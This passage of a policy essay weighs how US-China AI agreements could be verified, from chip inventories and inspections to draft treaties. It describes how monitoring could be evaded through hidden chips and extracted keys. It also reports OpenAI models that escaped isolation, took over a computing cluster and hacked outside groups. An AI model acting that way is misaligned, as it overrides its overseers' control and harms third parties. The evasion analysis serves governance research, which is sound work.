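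Verification mattered much more in the talks that led to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. When experts met in Geneva in 1958 to discuss how to detect nuclear tests, they had data from only one contained underground explosion, an American test of 1.7 kilotons. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) explains the one method the experts accepted for telling a test from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards, so the ground first moves up at every distant station, while an earthquake should first move it down at some of them.

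The experts settled on a British plan for 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land. These would identify about 90% of earthquakes as large as a five-kiloton explosion, leaving between 20 and 100 suspicious events a year for inspectors to visit. The Soviet Union wanted a veto over each visit. By 1963 the United States was insisting on seven inspections and the Soviet Union would accept only three, according to the Congressional Record. The treaty therefore excluded underground tests. It banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each side could monitor with its own equipment, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes.

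Countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades. Yet by the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. Richards and Zavales estimate that the network of posts would have performed about ten times better than that if anyone had built it. Both superpowers had started paying for serious research only around 1960, too late to help the negotiators.

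SALT I, the 1972 agreement that limited American and Soviet missile forces, needed no inspectors. A similar American proposal, the "Freeze" of 1964, had failed because it required them. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to spy satellites. The negotiators also switched to limiting launchers, because satellites could count silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves.

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in the same year, shows what can happen when a treaty bans something that outsiders cannot observe. A British draft had included verification, but American and Soviet negotiators removed it. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the start of a new Soviet programme to about 1972. Its scientists used genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses more useful as weapons. President Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme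 and admitted in 1992 that it had violated the convention. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, so it lost little by signing, but its signature gave Soviet leaders no reason to fear being caught.

Careful design can reduce the trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets. In talks on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them at its own factories. The 1987 treaty instead provided for a sensor at a factory gate. The sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing the design of permitted ones. Much of the research on AI verification is a search for similar methods.

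### What outsiders can see

Chip production is the easiest part of AI to monitor. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore record most new chips, though they would also need access to Huawei's suppliers in China.

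Satellites can find large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips use. A site of this size has cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 chips needs only the sort of chillers that hospitals and supermarkets have, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. This estimate is based on one study, in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may well be able to detect smaller sites.

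Outsiders still know little about where AI chips are. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the total. Epoch looked only for the biggest sites, so a wider search would find more.

A satellite picture or an electricity bill can't show whether chips are answering customers' questions or training a model that breaks an agreement. Algorithms are even harder to observe, because a laboratory can discover a much better training method without buying more chips. If AI systems were doing the laboratory's research, outsiders might see no change even as its progress sped up. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how to check limits on research itself, but acknowledges that such work could also help evaders.

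Negotiators can avoid part of this problem by limiting something visible that the hidden activity depends on, as they did in SALT I. For AI, this is usually compute.

### The available methods

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that chips did the work their owner declared, and that nobody did large amounts of undeclared work, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one. The paper describes six fairly independent layers of checks, three that use technology and three that rely on people. Each layer might be enough by itself once fully developed.

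*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also covers chip inventories and inspections. Scher and Thiergart think that most verification methods need years of research before anyone could use them against a determined state, but they argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. The table draws mainly on these two reports.

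| Method | What it can detect | What it may expose | Readiness and likely wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories | Missing or diverted chips | Number, type and location of chips | Inspectors could start counting at once; secure remote location checks need more work |
| Data-centre inspections | Undeclared chips, changes to equipment | Layout, capacity, suppliers | Usable now, given access |
| Security features on chips | What a chip has computed | Models, code and data if the security fails | Basic versions exist; strong ones need research and probably new chips |
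| Devices beside chips | Work that differs from the declaration | Data passing between chips, unless it stays on site | Under two years to design and test one version, then time to install it |
| Re-running declared work | False records | Code, data and weights, unless both sides trust the facility | Probably years for training |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Anything the staff know | Trade and military secrets | Usable now; reliability unclear |
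| National intelligence | Hidden sites and projects | Whatever the agencies can steal | Already in use |

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, makes pessimistic assumptions but still finds that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware, though others would need large investments in new equipment.

### Counting chips and visiting data centres

For an inventory, each country would first declare its AI chips. Inspectors would visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. They could also record new chips at the factory and track them to their destination. Scher and Thiergart think this is more reliable than hunting for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at training one model across many separate sites.

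A chip could also help prove its location. Servers at known places would send it signals and time the replies, which would show the maximum distance between the chip and each server. The owner would reveal only a rough location and wouldn't have to let anyone into the site. But each chip would need a secret key to identify itself, and someone who extracted the key could make another device answer in its place. Existing chips probably don't protect their keys well enough to stop a government from extracting them.

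Export controls give the United States a reason to try verification methods now, because laboratory tests before shipment can't show where a chip ends up. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) assesses remote checks such as video tours in which an auditor directs the person holding the camera. It rates this technique as relatively established but relatively invasive, and suggests that experience with exports could help prepare for international agreements. These trials would leave an important gap, because American auditors would check chips abroad but nobody would check chips in the United States.

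*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that physical inspections of data centres don't need to wait for new technology. The difficulty is the labour required, because inspectors can't be everywhere all the time. The paper also cites an auditing framework whose highest level includes short-notice visits, destructive tests on hardware samples and continuous monitoring for deception. The framework's designers considered that level not yet feasible.

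Inspectors can count chips without being able to tell what the chips are computing. One way to address this is to restrict how much data can flow between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large updates, whereas a model that answers questions in text sends out very little data. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. These chips could serve customers efficiently but would work poorly as part of a large training run.

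Inspectors would have to examine the cables and other hardware, but they wouldn't need to read any code. This is perhaps the closest AI equivalent to the sensor at the missile factory. It wouldn't help with data centres that have permission to train models, and it would need rethinking if small groups of chips could produce the dangerous advances.

### Devices on and beside the chips

Security features built into a chip could record what it does and show an inspector that the record is genuine. Some chips already have basic versions, which cloud companies use to protect their customers' data. Baker and colleagues think this approach could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But inspectors would have to trust the chip's maker. Chinese inspectors would be reluctant to rely on records from American chips, and Americans would doubt records from Huawei's.

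Devices separate from the chips avoid part of this problem. A network tap copies the data passing between chips so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. A power meter helps them estimate the total amount of computing. Engineers could add both to existing data centres. Baker and colleagues warn that it will probably still be possible to circumvent these devices and the features on chips until researchers have solved several problems and outside teams have tested the designs by attacking them.

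Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would add a secure processor to each AI chip. This processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work and control which other chips it connects to. A protective enclosure would disable or destroy the chip if it detected tampering. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a way to count operations across many chips, which a limit on training compute would require. Scher and Thiergart think that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

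The United States and China would both have to trust the device used to check compliance. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that the two sides design it together, with each having to justify every choice, so that it is harder to hide a weakness. Alternatively, each side could supply its own secure processor, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. The two sides could also put one enclosure inside another.

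Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose taking one finished device in every thousand and testing it thoroughly. If someone had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the tests would have a 63% chance of catching at least one, and with 5,000 the chance would be more than 99%. Sampling is therefore good protection against a large secret training run, which needs many chips. It protects a model's weights much less, because a thief might need only one compromised device to extract them.

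A FlexHEG can block work as well as report it, which would make enforcement faster. But a device that could only report would be easier to accept, because Chinese officials would see a risk that Washington might one day use the blocking function to switch off their data centres. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any such action.

### Checking the declared work

The owner of AI chips could show that its records are accurate by letting inspectors repeat part of the work. The owner would store a record of everything the chips did and give the inspectors a "hash" of each piece. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that doesn't reveal the contents but changes if anyone alters them. The inspectors would later pick some pieces at random, and the owner would have to produce the matching records. A separate computer would then run that work again to check whether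 the results agreed.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a full system of this kind for use between the United States and China. Network taps would create the hashes, and the confidential records would never leave the data centre. Each side would supply its own computers for the repeat runs and compare the results, so neither would have to trust the other's chips. Guards and cameras would protect the equipment. The system is meant to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install, but engineers have yet to meet these targets.

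The system wouldn't have to catch every violation. Cankaya argues that a state cheating in secret has to avoid detection every time, because inspectors need to catch it only once. Deterrence works if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught is greater than the expected gain. This may be too hopeful when the gain is very large, since a government might accept a high risk of discovery if it expected a few months of secret training to bring a decisive advantage.

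Checks on training are less advanced than checks on models already in use. In a LessWrong discussion of *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, one commenter recommends checking models in use first and relying on audits of finished models until training checks are ready. A limit on training compute would then lack one of the most useful checks at first.

Several parts of such a system had moved towards testing by mid-2026. Cankaya links to a first test by Amodo Design of memory wiping, which would help prevent hidden work and leaks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a design for a gateway that would record everything passing between a group of AI chips and the outside world. According to the paper's summary, a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. This would cost very little compared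 with a large data centre.

Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined have also shown, according to Lawfare, that several organisations could inspect a piece of code together and then run it on one another's private data without seeing the data. A trial between rivals would be a much harder test, because these participants were partners and none of them had a government's resources or a strong reason to cheat.

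### People and intelligence agencies

Employees may know things that no device can detect, such as a secret project or a sudden improvement in an algorithm. Inspectors could interview them separately and look for inconsistencies, or governments could protect and reward people who report violations. Neither method needs new technology. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, but the value of these programmes depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

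The Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that insiders can reveal a lot about a programme, but that it may take years. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from scientists and administrators in its civilian branch, Biopreparat, who defected or who spoke or wrote about their work after the Soviet Union collapsed. Even the managers among them weren't cleared to know about the highest-level decisions. An insider's report about AI would be of little use if it came years late.

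China's travel restrictions on AI experts make it harder for foreign inspectors to interview them, because an engineer who can't freely leave the country takes a serious risk by talking. An agreement could require both governments to let certain staff travel and speak privately with inspectors. Companies would want the questions to stay narrow, since an engineer who can describe a violation can usually also reveal the company's best methods.

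Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's consent, and they already do. They might intercept messages about a secret training run or recruit someone who works on it. But an agency that finds evidence may not be able to share it without exposing its source, so other countries would have to trust its judgement, which could be wrong. Before the Iraq War, American agencies knew that Iraq had hidden weapons programmes in the past, and they wrongly presumed from the lack of direct evidence that it was hiding them again.

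### A cap on training compute

Suppose the United States and China agreed that nobody would use more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations to train a model, which is 100 times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Suppose also that China declared one million AI chips, each as fast as an H100, and opened them to inspection.

The example assumes that an H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and that a training run uses 40% of this speed. Running for a year without interruption, one chip would perform about 1.26 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. A developer training a model from scratch on hidden chips would need about 80,000 of them to exceed the cap within a year, or 160,000 to exceed it within six months.

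Inspectors would have several chances to discover 80,000 hidden chips. The chips would use 80 megawatts, at one kilowatt each including their share of the other equipment. Satellites seem to find data centres reliably above 10 megawatts. The chips would also leave traces in sales records, and builders, technicians and researchers would know about the site. If inspectors found it three months into a year-long training run, the run would be only a quarter finished.

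The chip count alone might not prove the violation. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million chips to China, so a declaration of one million would leave 120,000 unexplained, which is more than enough for the violation. But China could reply that the estimate was wrong or that some chips had broken, and inspectors might struggle to prove otherwise. Their independent estimate would have to be accurate to within about 8% to expose the violation from the count alone.

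China could also break the cap with the chips it had declared. One million chips could perform 12.6 times the permitted number of operations in a year, so a prohibited run would need only about 8% of their time. Inspectors would have to account for more than 92% of the chips' working hours to rule out such a run. Counting the chips would not reveal the violation, so inspectors would need to restrict the connections between chips or check the declared work.

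The result depends heavily on how high the negotiators set the cap. The next table uses the same assumptions but puts all the hidden chips at one site.

| Cap (operations) | Hidden chips needed for one year | Power | How the site would look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 80,000 | 80 MW | A large data centre with obvious cooling equipment |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 8,000 | 8 MW | Just below the size that satellites find reliably |
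| 10<sup>25</sup> | 800 | 0.8 MW | Similar to an ordinary commercial building |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 80 | 0.08 MW | Small enough for a shipping container |

A real violator might need fewer chips, because newer chips are faster and lower-precision arithmetic can speed them up further. Interruptions would increase the number needed. A developer that secretly continued training an existing model would also need fewer chips, which is one reason for an agreement to protect finished weights as well as count compute.

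### Cheaper training and hidden sites

A fixed cap becomes less useful as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that took 80,000 chips at the start would take 10,000 after three years, close to the limit of satellite detection. After seven years, about 600 would be enough. Governments could lower the cap to keep up, but they would then have to monitor many more companies, universities and small data centres.

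Koopmanschap and Barten find that the search for hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail as the threshold falls. Inspectors can still follow each new chip from the factory and monitor the data centres they know about, at greater cost. But a small unknown site looks much like any other building, and even a fairly large one may escape notice if a government tries hard to conceal it. Hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips can't be ruled out, a range that includes the 80,000 in the example.

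The number of existing AI chips limits how many a country could hide. After outsiders have traced as many chips as they can, perhaps a million worldwide will remain unaccounted for. If governments tracked every new chip from then on, these untracked chips would gradually become outdated. Starting to track chips early is useful even if the two countries are nowhere near a treaty, because a country that waits until it wants an agreement will have several more years of unrecorded chips to find.

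Inspectors need to find only the sites large enough to produce dangerous models. Missing a site of 500 chips would matter little if those models need 80,000 chips, but a great deal if they need only 500. Agreements would be hardest to verify if they banned capabilities that a small team could develop cheaply. A ban on certain kinds of algorithmic research might have most of the weaknesses of the Biological Weapons Convention.

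### Who inspects

American inspectors in a Chinese data centre would learn about more than compliance, as would Chinese inspectors in an American one. A neutral organisation could see everything and report only whether each country was keeping the agreement. Coe and Vaynman think this could in principle remove the trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets, but both governments would have to believe that the organisation was impartial and that the other side's spies had not infiltrated it.

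Iraq had reason to doubt both in the 1990s. The CIA had placed people in UN inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with opponents of Saddam Hussein. Inspectors needed to see his palaces because they were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. When he obstructed visits, American officials took it as a sign that he had something to hide, although he had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996.

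Mixed teams might reduce the risk of spying. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each major bloc keep a representative at every factory that makes the secure devices, and Cankaya proposes inspectors from different backgrounds who watch one another. A Chinese laboratory that worked for the army would probably still refuse to admit Americans. Military sites could be exempted, but they would then be an obvious place to hide a training run.

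The two countries may also want different kinds of access. Coe and Vaynman expect open societies to be easier to monitor from outside, so Washington would need inspectors in China more than Beijing would need them in the United States. Chinese models, however, are in some ways easier to inspect than American ones, because Chinese developers publish the weights of some of their best models. The two countries might exchange American access to Chinese data centres for Chinese access to test results on American models, although American companies would worry about what the tests revealed.

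Even a good system will produce false alarms. A hash might fail to match because of a software bug or a cosmic ray. If inspectors treat every mismatch as cheating, the agreement will soon collapse, but a country that can always blame a malfunction has less reason to comply. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on a series of steps, each requiring more disclosure than the last, until it is clear whether the mismatch was an error or a deliberate violation. They would also have to agree on who makes that judgement, and neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other make it.

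## Proposed agreements and how each would work

Negotiators could ask the United States and China to stop training more capable AI models, train them more slowly, give up a few dangerous uses, or only prepare for a later agreement. A stricter agreement would do more to prevent loss of control of AI, but both governments would be less likely to sign it today. Each would compare the terms with what it expects without a deal, so a workable proposal has to leave both the country that is ahead in AI and the one that is behind better off.

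### A halt

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Tens of thousands of people signed it. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely. It doesn't specify an inspector, a penalty, or the threshold at which the ban would apply.

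Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a draft treaty that would put such a ban into practice. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, and think that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. Nobody knows which training run would first produce superintelligence, so their draft sets low limits:

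- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations.
- Nobody may use more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train an existing model further.
- Developers need approval and monitoring for any run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations, and may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Anyone with a group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep it in a monitored facility.

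The agreement would cap the compute used to train new models at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. DeepSeek used about four times the cap to train R1, so nobody could legally train another model on that scale. People could keep using existing models.

At 40% of their peak speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the limit for new models, so a small unmonitored group of chips would be poorly suited to exceeding it. But the same chips would reach the limit for further training of existing models in about six months. Further training therefore looks like a more practical way to break the treaty, especially since anyone can download the weights of some strong Chinese models.

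More efficient training methods would also erode these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would fall within the main limit in a little over four years. The draft therefore bans research into better methods for building general-purpose models. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so inspectors could interview many of them. Developers of narrow systems, such as self-driving cars, could continue their work.

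The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, initially as its only members. The Council would act by consensus, and either member could veto the decisions of a technical body below it. The head of that body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. "Challenge" inspections of suspicious sites would also need the Council's approval. Read literally, this rule seems to let either country block an inspection of itself, although both would continue to use their own intelligence agencies to check compliance.

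Most other countries would also need to join the treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both paused, someone elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years. Countries that refused to join would lose access to AI chips. Members would respond to a violation with diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project themselves. The draft presumes that anyone who breaks its training limits is trying to build superintelligence, so accusers wouldn't have to prove intent.

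*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that institutions strong enough to enforce a global pause could make permanent tyranny more likely. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They reply that racing is more dangerous in this respect, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This reply is strong if superintelligence is only a few years away. If it is decades away, people would live under the surveillance all that time before it prevented anything.

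The draft was designed to stop AI development before anyone trained a model that could do much of AI research itself, and it may already be too late for that. Once such a model exists, inspectors would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would be much more intrusive. By September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) described AI's growing ability to build its successors as the main reason for drastically faster progress.

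Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of a halt, but that seems only partly right. American companies could keep running models that nobody else could legally match, though they could no longer use their larger supply of chips to build better ones. China would not fall further behind, but it would have to accept second place. Some Chinese officials would find that familiar, since leading strategists in China's army describe arms control as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*.

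Both countries would still gain from a halt if they thought continuing would probably end in disaster. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government is worried enough to sign. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the stricter rules later.

### A slowdown under joint inspection

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a somewhat looser deal, called Plan A, and describes it in a story that is not meant as a prediction. In the story, the United States and China ban runaway automated AI research and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI still changes a great deal before then, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans do paid work, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

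Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes checks in which each country would find almost all its chips and move them to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where the other country could send auditors. Auditors would also work in chip factories. The monitoring equipment would take one to two years to get ready. The United States could then account for at least 98.5% of China's chips.

By Epoch AI's count of China's chips, the remaining 1.5% is about 17,000, which might stay hidden. If they were as fast as H100s, they could perform about 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a year, roughly 200 times the limit in the halt treaty. Plan A therefore has to rely on a hidden project being too slow to win.

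A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project blog quotes the scenario's estimate that a covert project would have less than a 10% chance of success, odds meant to make cheating pointless. The reader disagrees that cheating would be pointless, because a deal that slowed American progress would benefit China even if its secret project failed. But China would also get that benefit by complying, so it is more a reason for Beijing to sign, and for Washington to hesitate, than a reason for Beijing to cheat.

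Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A skips the hardest part of the negotiation. Two governments can both fear a catastrophe and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sees frontier research and who inspects sites with military links. He argues that the plan avoids this problem by giving China much of what it would want, but that those terms would deter Washington.

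In a crisis, fear could make both governments more willing to make concessions. *The Scramble*, another forum post, imagines a president who has to work out a policy on China and self-improving AI in an emergency, without years of preparation. But a crisis would not settle who keeps the lead, and the inspectors would still need equipment that takes a year or two to build.

### Pacing

In July 2026, employees of the leading American AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures the next day in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, and the total later passed 1,300. The employees wanted the ability to slow automated AI research, not an immediate slowdown, so people could sign without agreeing on how large the danger was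 or whether it was time to act.

Amodei's essay went further and called for a slowdown. He was worried by the faster progress and by the attack OpenAI's models had made on Hugging Face in July. According to Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, copies of the models that were supposed to be isolated exchanged hundreds of thousands of messages. They shared ways to break out, took control of an OpenAI computing cluster and hacked several outside organisations. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spend the time on safety.

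His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen in strict order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders ongoing access similar to that of its employees.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with legal help from their governments.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them.

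*Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that the outside evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company followed its own safety rules, examine training as well as finished models, and report incidents. This could help with models that a company never releases, because an outsider would know about them. Anthropic committed to this step at once. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same.

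Amodei compares the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors matter because the state can impose serious penalties. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* adds that bank examiners work for the supervisor, whereas an AI company would invite its own evaluators and keep a narrow power to redact what they write. David Sacks has pointed out that METR, the non-profit Amodei suggests for the job, shares investors and staff with Anthropic.

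An evaluator who finds a violation can tell the public, which may embarrass a company, but can't stop a training run. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) gives an example of voluntary restraint that didn't last. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks because its Astra model was so good at hacking. Outside testers later told the company that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and it released the model anyway. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has also allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

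Amodei's third step has four levels, each harder to agree on than the one before:

1. a ban on AI help with biological weapons;
2. tests of powerful models before release for hacking, biological and alignment risks (alignment means getting a model to act as its developers intend);
3. a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the SALT missile talks;
4. a full pause, which he considers unlikely because it would be so hard to verify.

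The speed limit would do the most to address his main worry, but it is not clear what inspectors would measure. Satellites could count the missile launchers that SALT limited, but nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside, as The New Indian Express points out. Suppose the two countries agreed that AI agents could use no more than a fifth of each company's compute for AI research. Inspectors could measure total use fairly easily, but to tell how much went to research, they would have to read the agents' work and find out whether the agents were fixing a customer's software or improving a training method.

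Researchers can't easily measure the results of self-improvement either. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers the idea of "pacing" to a "pause". A limit on inputs such as compute is easier to define, but Amodei admits that companies might be able to game it.

Timing is also a problem, because Amodei warned about swarms of agents within the next six to 12 months but argued that the United States should widen its lead over the next three to five years, which would give both sides more room to negotiate limits. If both estimates are right, American companies will have to slow down long before China agrees to. A delay of one to two years would use up most or all of the American lead on every published estimate. Amodei proposes holding China back at the same time, mainly through export controls and measures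 against distillation.

Washington could gain from this plan, since American companies would have more time for safety and might still stay ahead. Beijing would have much less reason to like it, because Chinese developers would lose access to chips and American models before negotiators asked them to accept limits from a weaker position. The New Indian Express applies Roussel and colleagues' model here and concludes that greater fear of catastrophe, not fewer chips, makes a lagging country stop racing. If so, sharing evidence of accidents with Chinese officials might do more for a pacing agreement than another round of export controls, though Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and only one sentence on sharing incident data.

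In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) turns mainly to American law. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit that prevents full recursive self-improvement, and pacing more generally. A law could provide the penalties that Karpf found missing. In the meantime, Anthropic has begun working with evaluators. Amodei also rejects a pause more firmly, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", and still wants talks with China alongside export controls.

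The United States could limit the pace of AI development without waiting for China to agree, but the limit would bind only American companies. Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees. But Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence and that the company pushes others to race by competing for the lead. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) also doubts that a company preparing to sell shares can be trusted to restrain its industry. These doubts strengthen the case for a law that doesn't depend on Amodei's motives.

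### Red lines

A red line bans a particular use or behaviour of AI, whatever the size of the model. The clearest example between the United States and China is Biden and Xi's 2024 statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, though it isn't binding. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, urging governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, governments have not done so.

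Some campaigners want to ban certain uses of AI, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Others want to ban certain behaviours by AI systems. At a 2024 meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, Chinese and Western scientists proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. A government could check for some of these uses and behaviours by testing models before release, and could investigate accidents afterwards, without having to count every chip.

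The attack on Hugging Face shows why it is hard for a treaty to prohibit particular AI behaviours. OpenAI's models broke almost any sensible rule against unauthorised hacking, but nobody had told them to. It would be strange to treat this as a deliberate American breach, and if governments expected that treatment, they would have a reason to hide such incidents. A better rule might require developers to take certain precautions and report any failure, and would be breached if they neglected to do either.

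Bans on uses face a different problem because many dangerous uses are valuable to armies and spies. Besides zero-day attacks, Werbach mentions AI persuasive enough to recruit intelligence agents.

The usual proposal is to start with something neither government wants, and biological weapons are the obvious choice. The Biological Weapons Convention already bans the weapons, and a new agreement could require AI developers to stop their models from helping anyone make them. Testers could check a public model by asking it dangerous questions, which is far easier than finding a secret laboratory.

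Even this modest rule would affect the two countries differently. Users can strip the safeguards from open-weight models, which include some of China's best. A strict ban might force Chinese developers to keep their most capable models private or remove dangerous knowledge from them before release. American companies that sell access to closed models would have less to change. Still, both countries would be safer from terrorists and neither would give up its competitive position, so they could probably agree on this binding limit sooner than any other.

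Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends delaying discussion of red lines until regular meetings between the two governments' technical experts have restored a minimum of trust. The experts would share research on risks without trading concessions. This seems sensible for complicated rules about behaviour but is less persuasive for biological weapons, where the two governments already agree on the principle.

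### An international agency or a joint laboratory

Several proposals would have an international body check AI. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested "something like an IAEA" for projects above a certain level of capability or compute. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to make sure countries don't divert material to weapons. An AI version could inspect data centres, test models and set security standards.

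Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* proposes a body that could certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. The United Nations would work alongside regional organisations and independent assessors, because people outside Amodei's coalition of democracies face the same dangers. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) describes a gradual move from voluntary pledges and independent evaluation to binding rules and an enforcement body.

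The IAEA is a limited precedent for an international AI agency. It inspects all declared nuclear material in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, but the United States and China made no such promise, and each chooses which of its civilian sites to open to inspection. If the IAEA finds that a country has broken its obligations, it can report the matter to the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto. A similar agency for AI would therefore need powers over the United States and China that the IAEA has never had.

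An international agency could still be useful for inspecting other countries while Washington and Beijing checked each other directly, much as the halt treaty would put the two of them above a shared technical body. China would probably welcome an agency linked to the UN, which would give Beijing a say over American companies. The United States would gain a way to monitor Chinese data centres, but its government distrusts UN bodies. Even a national regulator has been hard to create. The New Indian Express reports that a plan for a self-regulating industry body was abandoned in August after the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business called Trump and argued that it would entrench the top three laboratories.

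If the United States and China built advanced AI in a joint laboratory, neither would need to beat the other to it. One possible model is CERN, the European particle physics centre founded in 1954, where countries share equipment that most of them could not afford alone. CERN does no military work and publishes its results.

A joint laboratory would work only if both countries also stopped or strictly limited their own projects. Otherwise it would become a third competitor, and each country could use what it learned there at home. Publishing everything, as CERN does, would also spread dangerous methods. China would gain a great deal from access to American research and chips, which are the United States' main advantages over it. An American government would accept only if it feared the race more than it feared China catching up.

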